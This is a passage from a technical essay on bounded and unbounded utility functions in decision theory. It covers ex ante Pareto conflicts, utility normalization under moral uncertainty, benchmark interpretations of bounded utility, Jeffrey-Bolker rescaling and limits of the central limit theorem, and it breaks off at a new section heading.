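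A bounded total does give weight to the risk that everyone loses together. Suppose each of the 100 people tosses their own coin for 2.2 units instead of sharing one toss. The total is then the sum of many independent gambles, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 11. Expected social utility is about 0.52, which makes the gamble better than option A. Each person's chances are the same as with a single coin, and only that shared risk has changed.

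It isn't clear that a bounded total captures many people's view that a disaster which strikes everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate misfortunes. Only total welfare counts in an outcome, so losing everything together is bad only because it leaves the total low. The same loss would matter far less if there were a wealthy population in another galaxy.

It is also hard to justify refusing all 100 people the gamble they want. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, treats ex ante Pareto as a principle of respect for people's own attitudes to risk. He applies it only when everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and has reasonable preferences. The principle then doesn't require us to respect choices that rest on mistakes, and Cibinel finds this limited version very hard to resist.

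But he also shows that views other than bounded totals conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 0 units of welfare, with a coin toss deciding who gets the 10, and another gives them 5 units each for certain. Both people prefer the first policy if they enjoy risk, and the second if they dislike it. Ex ante Pareto implies that whichever policy they both prefer is better. But the first policy's two possible outcomes are equally good, since they differ only in who gets the 10. So the unequal outcome must be better than the equal one if people enjoy risk, and worse if they dislike it. Anyone who thinks that only welfare matters to how good an outcome is can't accept both judgments. An unbounded total also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, because it treats the two policies as equally good whatever people prefer.

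Prioritarians have a similar problem. They can apply the extra weight for the badly off to final outcomes or to each person's expected welfare. The first method can rank a gamble as worse overall even though it is better for everyone. Gustafsson, in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that the second method violates a version of the ex-ante Pareto principle that applies to series of choices.

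With infinitely many people, unbounded totals lead to a more serious conflict. Hong and Russell (2024) imagine a hotel in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* whose guests are split into a Red team and a Blue team. Each team is divided into groups, with 2^(n²) people in group n, so the first three groups have 2, 16 and 512 people. In both games, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. In the first game, another coin picks one of the teams, and if the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in group n of that team gets a cake. In the second game, everyone in group n of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss n + 1.

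| First heads | Cakes if one team wins | Cakes if both teams can win |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Toss 3 | 512 | 32 |

Everyone in group n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of getting a cake in either game, so by ex ante Pareto the games are equally good. But the first game always produces more cakes. If more cakes are better, we have to give up either ex ante Pareto or the principle that a gamble is better if it is certain to turn out better. Bounding each person's utility doesn't help, because no guest can get more than one cake anyway.

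Supporters of an unbounded total therefore can't claim that their view satisfies ex ante Pareto without exception. But they can point out that the hotel case requires infinitely many guests, while the bounded total violates the principle with 100 people and one coin toss. With a fixed, finite population and finite expectations, adding up everyone's expected utility always satisfies the principle.

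However, they can't simply cite Harsanyi's theorem in support. If the population can be any size, the sum of utilities has no upper limit. As we saw, the axioms of expected utility theory force a bound when extended in the usual way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, so Harsanyi's premises can't all hold for such gambles. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) avoids this problem. It starts with a single ranking of gambles for individuals and proves that this determines the overall ranking, given fairly weak principles of Pareto and impartiality. The proof doesn't assume continuity or that every pair of gambles can be compared. If the individual ranking obeys the independence axiom, overall good is still an expected total, though its values may not be ordinary numbers.

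Someone who wants both a bound and ex ante Pareto could rank populations by average utility instead. If each person's utility has a limit, so does the average, however many people there are. But suppose 100 people have a utility of 0.9 each. On this view, it is better to add one person with a bad life, at −0.1, which lowers the average to 0.89, than to add 100 people with decent lives, at 0.5, which lowers it to 0.7.

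*Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023) argues that when the population is uncertain, ranking gambles by their expected average can favour one that is worse for everyone it affects. Suppose Ann will be alone if a coin lands heads, and will live with nine other people at 5 units each if it lands tails. She would rather gain 3 units on tails than 2 on heads. But 2 units on heads raise the average by 2, because she is alone, while 3 units on tails raise it by only 0.3. So the expected average is higher under the option that is worse for her, and nobody else is affected.

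### Combining people or theories that disagree

In the examples so far, we assumed that we can measure everyone's welfare on one scale. Often we know only what people prefer. The unit of each person's utility function is then arbitrary, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. We can't tell from two people's preferences whether the difference between coffee and tea matters more to one than the difference between beer and vodka matters to the other. The same problem arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each one some influence.

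If people's utility functions are bounded, we can rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and then add up the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. It gives everyone the same range, so nobody gains influence by writing their utilities in larger numbers.

Scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 doesn't work for an unbounded function, which has no highest score to set to 1. If someone's utility is the number of lives saved, we could cap it at N lives, but then each life is worth only 1/N on the new scale. As we raise the cap, her preferences about any ordinary number of lives count for less and less. We could instead set the scale using only the available options, since a finite list always has a best and a worst. Adding an option can then change how much each person's preferences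 count, even if nobody would choose it.

A common range also limits how much any one theory can affect the decisions of someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. If she adds up the theories' utilities without rescaling them, even a slight belief in a theory with unbounded utilities can make her a fanatic. If every theory's utilities run from 0 to 1, a theory to which she gives a probability of 1% can add at most 0.01 to the total.

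But a common range can give people very unequal influence over ordinary choices. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same preferences about their town, but Ann also cares whether a distant galaxy contains life, and this matters to her nine times as much as everything in the town combined. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst outcomes for the town are 1 apart for Bob but only 0.1 apart for Ann, so Bob has ten times her influence over every local decision.

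Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for giving everyone's utilities equal variance instead. Their method assigns each option a probability, then divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. They think this does most to give everyone an equal say. The method doesn't require utilities to have an upper or lower limit, but it does need a probability distribution over the options.

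The choice of scale can change which option has the highest total. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must choose between X, Y and Z. The table gives their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and then the totals under three ways of scaling.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Carol | Equal range | Equal variance, options equally likely | Equal variance, Z only 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.90 | **4.45** | 5.22 |
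| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2.00** | 4.35 | **5.47** |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.05 |

With equal ranges, Y wins. With equal variance, X wins if we treat the options as equally likely. Ann puts Z halfway between the other two, so her scores are less spread out than Bob's, and equalizing the variance increases her influence. In the last column, X and Y each have a probability of 45%. Carol finds these two options nearly equal, so putting most of the probability on them increases her influence, and Y wins again. The winner therefore depends on how probable we take Z to be, even though Z comes last every time.

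Another method, described in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, sets each function's average to 0 and its maximum to 1. It selects X if the options are equally likely, but it requires an upper limit on each function and a probability distribution over the options.

People can also manipulate the scales. If Bob pretends that Z is halfway between X and Y for him, his influence under equal variance rises to match Ann's, and Y wins by 4.67 to 4.45. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no method of this kind is immune to lying unless it lets one person decide everything. It describes the search for a principled method, which involved Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, as a failure in a certain sense, because no method was clearly the best.

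A common range limits how much a single theory can influence a choice, but equal variance doesn't. Suppose a theory gives every option the same score except one, which it scores far higher. If that option has a probability of one in a million in the distribution, rescaling the theory to a variance of 1 puts the option about 1,000 units above the others. Someone who gives this theory a probability of 1% must then add about 10 units in favour of that option. A rival theory with a probability of 99% and two equally likely scores can add only about 2 units against it.

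The distribution must also have a finite variance, which is stricter than requiring a finite mean. In our earlier example, the value at stake exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, which gave it a mean of 3. If those probabilities describe the options and someone's utility equals the value, her expected utility is finite but the variance of her utility is infinite. Dividing her utilities by that variance would reduce every difference she cares about to zero.

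## Whether a bound brings assumptions about distributions back

Someone with unbounded utilities can rank her options by expected utility only if her beliefs have thin enough tails. Bounding her utilities removes that requirement. But every bounded utility function has a shape, which we can describe as a probability distribution, so a bound may only move the assumption from her beliefs to her utility function.

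A bound does avoid one problem completely. Take a gamble whose value follows a Cauchy distribution with its centre at zero and a width of 1. It has no mean. Now let the utility of a value v be

u(v) = ½ + arctan(v/10)/π

This utility function rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when v is zero. Gains and losses balance, so the expected utility is exactly ½. Adding 5 to every result raises the expected utility to about 0.64.

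A bound also limits how much improbable outcomes can matter. Moving a total probability of p from some outcomes to others changes expected utility by at most p. A one-in-10^100 chance of a St. Petersburg gamble makes expected utility infinite if the utility function is unbounded, but changes it by at most 1/10^100 if the function is bounded.

If we require this kind of stability, a bound follows. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) restates a 1972 theorem by the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont, which uses a strong continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if the probabilities in a series of gambles approach those of a final gamble, and every gamble in the series is at least as good as a given option, then the final gamble is too. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/n chance of a prize with utility n², and otherwise nothing, with utility 0. As n grows, this gamble approaches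 a certainty of nothing. But its expected utility is n, so every gamble in the series is at least as good as a sure outcome with utility 1. Getting nothing is worse than that outcome, so the axiom rules out such prizes. A defender of unbounded utility will reject the axiom, because she thinks prizes can grow fast enough to make up for vanishing probabilities.

### Utility as the chance of beating a benchmark

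In our first example, someone gave having nothing a utility of 0, a car 0.3 and a house 1. We can compare each prize with a random draw that produces a car with probability 0.3 and a house with probability 0.7. With nothing, she never does as well as the draw. With a car, she does at least as well 30% of the time, and with a house, she always does. The utility of each prize is therefore the probability that it is at least as good as the draw. Likewise, the expected utility of a gamble is the probability that its outcome is at least as good as the draw. For example, a coin toss between the house and nothing has an expected utility of ½, and it does at least as well as the draw half the time.

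We can call the random draw a benchmark. Any increasing, continuous utility function that runs from 0 to 1 has one, because these properties make it a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no higher than each level. If V is the benchmark, then u(x) is the probability that V is at most x. Provided that a gamble X is independent of V, averaging over the results of X gives

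E[u(X)] = P(V ≤ X)

Maximizing expected utility is then the same as maximizing the chance of doing at least as well as the benchmark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi showed that we can state the whole theory this way, without mentioning utility. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended the result to Savage's theory. If an agent obeys Savage's axioms, we cannot tell from her choices whether she is maximizing expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

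The arctangent function above corresponds to a Cauchy benchmark with a width of 10. The difference between two independent Cauchy quantities is also Cauchy, with a width equal to the sum of theirs. Our gamble is centred at 5 and the widths sum to 11, so it beats the benchmark with probability ½ + arctan(5/11)/π, which is about 0.64.

If one gamble stochastically dominates another, it is at least as likely to beat any independent benchmark. If neither dominates, Castagnoli and Li Calzi's equivalence implies that each gamble is more likely than the other to beat some benchmarks.

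### The same two options under different benchmarks

A normal benchmark shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose the benchmark has mean m and standard deviation s, so that u(x) = Φ((x − m)/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Suppose also that a gamble X is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If X and V are independent, their difference is normal with mean μ − m and variance s² + σ². The gamble wins when this difference is positive, so

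E[u(X)] = Φ((μ − m)/√(s² + σ²))

Now compare a fairly safe option, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, with a risky one, with mean 8 and standard deviation 20.

| Benchmark mean, m | Benchmark standard deviation, s | Expected utility of safe option | Expected utility of risky option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.691 | 0.640 | Safe |
| 0 | 100 | 0.520 | 0.531 | Risky |
| 10 | 10 | 0.309 | 0.464 | Risky |

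Every row uses the same beliefs about the options and the same limits on utility. Only the width of the benchmark, s, changes between the first two rows, and the ranking switches when s passes about 16. If the benchmark is much wider than both gambles, the utility function is almost straight over the likely results, so the option with the higher mean ranks first. In the last row, both options have means below the benchmark's, and the risky option is better because it has a greater chance of reaching the benchmark.

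This utility function gets steeper as x rises towards m and flatter beyond it, so the agent seeks risk below m and avoids it above m. Bordley and LiCalzi connect this to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. A benchmark near what someone already has would produce that pattern. A utility function that is concave everywhere corresponds to a benchmark whose lowest values are the most likely. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare this kind of risk aversion to a belief in Murphy's law, although the pessimism is about the benchmark, not the gamble.

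A benchmark can also widen over time. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine someone who must decide now for her future self, and expects the centre of her target to drift at random. If each year's drift has variance d², then the variance of the target after t years, seen from today, is s² + td². Suppose s and d are both 10. In the example above, the safe option is still better for her future self one year from now, when the variance will be 200. The risky option is better for her future self two years from now, when the variance will be 300, even though she has learned nothing new about either option.

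### The tail of the benchmark

The two bounded functions we have used most often have very different benchmarks. The function v/(v + k) corresponds to a benchmark that exceeds v with probability k/(v + k). This benchmark has a median of k, but its mean is infinite because its tail is as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's. Russell's halving function, 1 − (½)^v, corresponds to a benchmark whose chance of exceeding v halves each time v increases by one unit.

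The benchmark's tail gives the largest risks a person would take for an extremely large prize. Suppose she could exchange a sure value v for a gamble between that prize and nothing. If the chance of nothing is less than 1 − u(v), which is also the chance that the benchmark exceeds v, she will accept the gamble for a large enough prize.

The table compares three benchmarks with a median of 100. The last is the upper half of a bell curve centred at zero.

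| Sure value she would risk | Limit on risk, v/(v + 100) | Limit on risk, 1 − (½)^(v/100) | Limit on risk, half of a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 1 in 65 billion |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^990 |

All three functions run from 0 to 1 and assign the same utility to a value of 100. But for a large enough prize, someone with 10,000 happy years would accept almost a 1% risk of losing them under the first function, and practically no risk under the other two. So the question of how heavy the tails are, which an agent with unbounded utilities must ask about the outcomes of her options, comes back for an agent with bounded utilities as a question about her own willingness to take risks.

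### Whether the benchmark is a belief

A bounded utility function sometimes contains a factual assumption that might be wrong, because its benchmark is part of the world. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that government contractors often know the exact specifications they have to meet, while most commercial firms are uncertain about what their customers require. A firm that cares only about satisfying its customers should value quality x at the probability that x is good enough. Its utility function is a belief about what customers require, which market research can correct.

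Uncertainty about the rest of the world can play the same role. In Tarsney's argument about dominance, an agent doesn't know the background value B that will exist whatever she does. Suppose she cares only whether the total reaches some target t. An option that adds X succeeds if X is at least t − B. So t − B is the benchmark, and her beliefs about the background determine the whole shape of her utility function. Tarsney's rule doesn't require choosing t, because it ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as likely to reach every target and more likely to reach some.

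Most people who want more happy life, or more good for others, don't have a target like this. Decision theorists have sometimes called utilities "preference probabilities" and kept them separate from real probabilities, because no observable event corresponds to them. Bordley and LiCalzi supply the event by introducing a target, but the mathematics doesn't show that the agent has one.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the benchmark might represent. It might be what the agent expects to get if she turns down all the gambles and does something else. For example, a student could work part-time instead of taking part in an experiment. It might be a minimum acceptable result that she is unsure about. Or it might be the range of prizes that someone in her position can reasonably expect, given the gambles usually available to her. They admit that none of these is completely convincing,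 but find them more illuminating than the usual idea of measuring utility in units of its own.

Each reading could explain how someone came to have her preferences, but none makes those preferences depend on the facts. A student who learned that part-time work paid twice as much as she had thought might not change her mind about how much risk to take for a long life. So although someone with bounded utilities ranks gambles as if she were trying to beat a benchmark distribution, it is usually wrong to say that she must believe in one.

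The equivalence also depends on the benchmark being independent of the gamble. Bordley and LiCalzi use the example of investments under uncertain inflation. To put numbers on their example, suppose inflation is equally likely to be low or high, and an investor needs a return of 3% if it is low and 8% if it is high. One fund pays 4% when inflation is low and 9% when it is high, and a second pays the reverse. The first fund always meets her target and the second meets it half the time. But each has an even chance of paying 4% or 9%, so any utility function of the return alone gives them the same expected utility. To represent her preferences, we would need to measure returns after inflation or use a utility function that also depends on inflation.

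An agent who really has a target therefore needs beliefs about how it varies with her options, but one who only has a bounded utility function doesn't, because the benchmark that represents her preferences is independent of her options by construction. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use dependent benchmarks to represent some theories that reject expected utility.

The benchmark can also be harder to interpret when outcomes have several features. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* finds that some utility functions of several attributes don't have the form of a cumulative distribution. Suppose someone needs either a car or a bus pass, and having both is no better than having one. Her utility is 0 with neither and 1 otherwise. If this utility function were the joint distribution of a car benchmark and a bus-pass benchmark, a car alone would always meet both, so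 the bus-pass benchmark could never require a pass. Likewise, the car benchmark could never require a car. Having neither would then also be enough, which contradicts its utility of 0. Ranking whole outcomes from worst to best and using one benchmark on that ranking avoids the problem, so the bound doesn't cause it.

### The same preferences with different probabilities

So far, we have been able to keep the agent's utilities separate from her beliefs about the world. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, more than one combination of utilities and probabilities can sometimes represent the same preferences. An unbounded utility function and a bounded one can then both represent the same agent's preferences, each with its own probabilities.

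The economist and philosopher John Broome explains the theory in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990). The agent ranks prospects, which are propositions such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each prospect has a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. We can divide the swim into one where she gets cramp and one where she doesn't. The desirability of the swim is the average of these two, weighted by how likely each is if she swims. We can divide each of them again, according to whether she drowns, and so on without end, so no prospect is a final outcome whose desirability is independent of probabilities.

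We can define a prospect's value as its desirability multiplied by its probability, which is different from the amount of good in an outcome. When two prospects can't both be true, both their probabilities and their values add. The desirability of "one or the other" is then the total value divided by the total probability. Because probability and value together determine desirability, Bolker treats them as the basic quantities in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*.

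Now suppose that desirability, d, is never negative and that its average over everything that might happen is 1. We replace each prospect's desirability and probability, p, as follows:

new desirability = 2d/(d + 1)

new probability = p(d + 1)/2

For example, let the possibilities have desirabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. The average is 1, and there is no highest desirability.

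| Desirability | Probability | New desirability | New probability | Product in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4/3 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 3/2 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 8/5 | 5/64 | 1/8 |
| and so on | | | | |

The new desirabilities never reach 2, so they are bounded. Before we check that the agent's preferences are the same, we need to show that the new probabilities are valid. They are never negative, and their sum is half the sum of the old probabilities plus half the average desirability, which is ½ + ½ = 1. They also add correctly when we combine prospects, because each is half of p plus half of pd, and both p and pd add correctly.

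Next we multiply the two new quantities. The factors d + 1 and 2 cancel, leaving pd, as before. So the desirability of a combined prospect is still its total value divided by its total probability. Finally, 2d/(d + 1) always rises with d, so a prospect with a higher old desirability has a higher new one.

We can test this on the prospect that desirability is either 0 or 2. In the old version, its desirability is ¼ divided by ⅝, or 0.4. In the new version, it is ¼ divided by 7/16, or about 0.57, which is also what the formula gives for 0.4. In both versions, this prospect is better than the one with desirability 0 and worse than the one with desirability 1.

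The average doesn't have to be 1 at the start. If utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, we can shift and rescale it so that the lower limit is 0 and the average is 1. The formula also works in reverse, turning a bounded function that never reaches its upper limit into an unbounded one. Broome concludes that utility in this theory can be unbounded without anything being extremely desirable.

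The bounded version represents the same preferences, but it makes very good prospects less desirable and more probable. This can change the tails enormously. In an earlier example, the amount at stake exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, for every x above 1, and its mean was 3. If utility is this amount divided by 3, the average utility is 1 and the formula applies. The chance that more than a million units are at stake then rises from one in a billion to about one in 2,000.

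This change can't help someone whose expected utility is infinite, because the new probabilities then add up to infinity and no rescaling makes the average desirability equal to 1. The theory excludes that case anyway, since every prospect in it has a finite desirability.

### Why the change of scale needs a limit on one side

The method fails if utility is unbounded both above and below. Our formula would give a negative new probability to any prospect with a desirability below −1. For example, it would multiply the old probability of a prospect with a desirability of −3 by −1.

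Other versions of the formula work when the lower limit is further down. Suppose we set the average desirability to 0 and multiply each prospect's probability by 1 + cd, where d is its desirability and c is a positive number. If no prospect has a desirability below −10, any c smaller than 0.1 keeps the new probabilities positive. If none is below −1,000, c must be smaller than about 0.001. With no lower limit, every positive c gives some prospect a negative probability, and with no upper limit, every negative c does too. So if desirability has neither limit, c must be 0. That leaves the probabilities unchanged and allows only the usual shifting and rescaling of utilities, which can't make an unbounded function bounded.

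Unbounded utility therefore has an unexpected advantage in this theory, because an agent's preferences determine her probabilities uniquely if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Otherwise, according to a discussion of *subjective naturalism in decision theory savage vs jeffrey*, her preferences may fit more than one assignment of probabilities unless we add further conditions, such as judgments about which of two prospects is more probable. In our table, the old version makes the first prospect twice as probable as the second, while the new version makes them equally probable. If the agent judges the first more probable, the new version misrepresents her beliefs, although it predicts her preferences perfectly.

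This freedom disappears in theories where the agent ranks a wider range of gambles. Savage's agent can compare winning a house if it rains with winning the same house if a coin lands heads, and her choice shows which event she thinks is more probable. Jeffrey and Bolker don't require an agent to rank such bets, because the bets may be causally impossible. Broome points out that we can write down a gamble in which fine weather tomorrow depends on a coin toss, but the toss can't affect the weather. As *probability is real and value is complex* observes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities as given, so they can't be adjusted.

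The difference matters when we combine the preferences of several people. Broome proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory on the assumption that everyone's preferences are unbounded above and below and sufficiently independent of one another. Without these assumptions, it may be impossible to choose probabilities that everyone shares, and social utility may then not be a sum of individual utilities. Unbounded individual utilities help to prove Harsanyi's theorem here, although the last section gave reasons to think that the theorem is hard to combine with unbounded totals.

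Whether a bound hides an assumption about distributions depends on what we take as given. If an agent's probabilities come from evidence or from a sufficiently rich set of choices, we can't change them to fit a bounded function. If we have only her preferences among prospects in Jeffrey and Bolker's sense, and her utilities are bounded on at least one side, the claim that they are also bounded on the other may have no meaning until we choose her probabilities.

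### Adding up many bounded items

A bound could also lead to a distribution in a different way. Suppose the good in an outcome is the sum of many items, such as the gains of many people, and each item lies between fixed limits. A quantity confined to a range of length R has a standard deviation of at most R/2, so its variance is finite. Scaling people's utilities by their variance also requires the variance to be finite.

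If the items are independent, their variances add. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent items with the same distribution and a finite, positive variance is approximately normal. More exactly, the distribution of the sum minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, approaches a standard normal as the number of items grows.

Suppose each of a million people tosses a coin and gains 1 unit on heads and nothing on tails. The total has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so it lies within 1,000 of the mean about 95% of the time. Limiting each person's gain may seem to have produced the thin tails that a defender of unbounded totals was looking for.

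But the theorem needs more than limits on each item. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, a sum of random variables is normal only if they are independent and equally weighted. Equal weighting is stricter than necessary, but no small group of items may dominate the total. For example, suppose we toss a series of coins and the heads are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and adding more coins never turns it into a bell curve, because the first few coins account for nearly all the variation.

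Common causes are a bigger problem. Suppose a good economy gives each of the million people a 60% chance of gaining a unit, a bad one gives each of them a 40% chance, and the two are equally likely. Each person still has an even chance, and the mean is still 500,000. But the total is almost certain to be close to either 600,000 or 400,000. Its standard deviation is about 100,000 instead of 500, and totals near the mean, where a bell curve would peak, are very unlikely. Adding more people only makes the two peaks narrower relative to the total.

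The number of people can itself be a common cause, which is how the last section's gamble on population size could have infinite expected utility even though nobody's utility was above 1. The central limit theorem describes sums of a known, large number of items, so it can't be used to predict how many people there will be.

Even when the items are independent and equally important, the central limit theorem is a poor guide to extreme outcomes. The difference between the true distribution and the normal one becomes small as the number of items grows, but it can still be much larger than the probability of an extreme outcome. With a million fair coin tosses, the chance of at most 500,000 heads is about 0.5004, while the normal curve gives 0.5. An error of 0.0004 is harmless in the middle of the distribution, but it is far larger than a one-in-a-billion probability, which is the kind that matters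 for catastrophes.

We can see this from the chance that all million people get nothing. That outcome is 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, and the normal curve gives it a probability of about one in 10^217,000. The true probability for independent coins is about one in 10^301,000, so the normal curve greatly overstates it. But the curve can greatly understate the probability when a common cause affects everyone. If a disaster that deprives everyone at once has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, the chance that nobody gains anything is also one in 1,000.

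The normal curve can also understate the chance of heavy losses when the losses have no common cause. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of losing a unit. The expected number of losses is 1, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The chance of six or more losses is about one in 1,700. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, adjusted for losses coming in whole numbers, gives about one in 300,000. When losses are this rare, 1,000 people are too few for a good approximation.

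All these examples limit what each person can gain or lose, but a bound on the utility of total welfare does not. If utility is W/(W + k), where W is total welfare, one person's welfare can still be arbitrarily high, and everyone's welfare can depend on the same coin toss. The function specifies the utility of each value of W, but not how likely that value is.

Someone with this utility function doesn't need W to be normal, because she can calculate her expected utility from whatever distribution she thinks is right. The last section used the same bounded function for both a coin toss shared by 100 people and 100 separate tosses, although only the separate tosses produce an approximately normal total. If she assumed a normal total in both cases, she would miss the risk that everyone loses together, but that mistake would come from her model of the world, not from the bound.

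### Choosing the benchmark

Of the three ways distributions might return, only the benchmark affects every bounded agent. Heavy tails in the world can't refute it, because it isn't a claim about how probable extreme outcomes are. But someone has to choose at least one number in it, such as k in v/(v + k), or m and s in the normal case, and as we saw, changing these numbers can reverse the ranking of two options.

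Someone who counts every life equally can object that her utility function needs no such number. If utility is proportional to the number of lives, it makes no difference whether we count in ones or in billions, and no level is special. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe a linear function on the whole number line as corresponding to a benchmark that gives equal weight to all intervals of equal length. Statisticians sometimes use a distribution like this to represent complete ignorance about where a quantity lies. Because its total weight is infinite, it isn't a genuine probability distribution and no gamble has a real probability of beating it, but it doesn't favour any particular scale.

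This is a good objection to anyone who presents a bounded function as a purely technical way to make expectations finite. The idea that every life matters equally supports a linear function of the number of lives, but it is hard to think of a similar principle for setting k at a billion rather than a trillion. In climate economics, too, a bound gave finite answers, but they depended heavily on where the bound was set.

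The objection is weaker when the utility function describes a person's preferences. We can determine the benchmark k by asking which risks she would take, so she doesn't have to derive it from a principle. If she would give up a sure 100 happy years for an extremely long life only when her chance of success is above 50%, and her utility has the form v/(v + k), then k is 100. Her answers may be unstable or hard to give when the numbers are very large, but most people have the same trouble with questions about probabilities of one in a trillion.

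A group has to decide whether its members disagree about facts or want different things. Bordley and LiCalzi contrast a university department whose members share a target, such as becoming one of the top five in a national ranking, with one whose members each want to advance their own reputation. Members of the first department disagree about how much they have to publish to reach the target, which is a question of fact, so they can combine their benchmarks as they would any opinions, for example by taking an average. In the second department, if two members each give an outcome a 50% chance of meeting their own target, and the targets are independent, the outcome has a 25% chance of satisfying both members and a 75% chance of satisfying at least one. Whether the group should aim for both or for at least one is a question of fairness, which more information about the outcome can't settle.

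Uncertainty about the right benchmark is less dangerous than uncertainty about tails. Suppose someone can't decide whether s should be 10 or 100 in our example of the safe and risky options, so she gives the two utility functions equal weight. The safe option then has an expected utility of about 0.61, and the risky option about 0.59. She might reasonably doubt such a close result, but she can still compare the options, because an average of functions that stay between 0 and 1 also stays between 0 and 1, however many functions she includes.

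As we saw, uncertainty about a standard deviation can turn a gamble's normal distribution into a Cauchy distribution, and the gamble may then have no expected utility if utilities are unbounded. If someone is uncertain in the same way about the standard deviation of a normal benchmark, her benchmark becomes a Cauchy distribution, which corresponds to an arctangent utility function. Every gamble still has a finite expected utility. But the Cauchy benchmark has a much heavier tail than the normal one, so she will accept a larger risk of losing a very good outcome for a chance at an even better one.

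## When a model called unbounded is bounded in effect

Someone with a bounded utility function has to decide where it levels off, and someone with an unbounded one often makes a similar decision unknowingly when she chooses which outcomes to put in her model or how to calculate its results. For example, a charity evaluator might count every life equally, so that utility is the number of lives saved and has no upper limit, but use a spreadsheet in which the best outcome is saving eight billion people. No outcome in her spreadsheet then has a utility above eight billion.

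### Three tests

We can test a model like this in three ways. The formula test is whether the utility function is bounded over every value it could apply to. The outcome test is whether it is bounded over the outcomes the model allows. The tail test is whether extreme outcomes noticeably change the expected utilities of the options the model compares. To run the tail test, we cap utility at a high level and see how much the expected utilities change. If there are large losses, we also set a floor at a low level.

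The evaluator's function is unbounded by the formula test and bounded by the outcome test. The result of the tail test depends on her options. If one of them has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people, that outcome adds 8,000 expected lives and might decide her choice. If every option saves between ten and a hundred people, the upper limit of her spreadsheet doesn't affect her choice.

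Extreme outcomes can matter even if the utility function is bounded. Suppose utility is v/(v + k), where v is the number of lives saved and k is a trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives is about 500 times as good as saving 1,000 for certain. If we treat saving more than 100 million lives as no better than saving 100 million, the gamble is only a tenth as good as saving 1,000 for certain.

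### Lists of outcomes that end

Christiano noted that any utility function over a finite list of outcomes is bounded, because the list has a best and a worst member. Suppose the only possible outcomes are saving nobody, 1,000 people or a million. Someone who values every life equally will give up a certain 1,000 for a chance of a million only if that chance is better than one in 1,000. She refuses a chance of one in 10,000, and the model contains no prize large enough to make her accept those odds, so she isn't fanatical within it. But if we add the outcome of saving 10^30 people, she will give up the certain 1,000 for any chance of it better than one in 10^27.

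Adding that outcome doesn't change how she ranks the old gambles, because each life still adds the same amount of utility. So she can still appeal to the idea that every life matters equally. If her list is long enough to include everyone elsewhere, she can also ignore people her choice doesn't affect. But she can't claim to have avoided fanaticism, because her list just leaves out the prizes that would tempt her.

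A finite list also avoids the contradictions in St. Petersburg gambles, which need infinitely many outcomes. This may not be enough, even though a finite mind can only consider finitely many possibilities at once, because someone listing the ways the universe might be may find no natural place to stop. As we saw with ordinary donations, her expected utility may then never settle as the list grows, so her choice would depend on when she stopped listing.

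Computers impose a limit too. The standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers can't represent anything above about 1.8 × 10^308, so a program that stores utilities this way always counts as bounded under the outcome test. Few models come near that limit, and it would be odd to call the people who build them defenders of bounded utility because of a number format.

### Banks that run out of money

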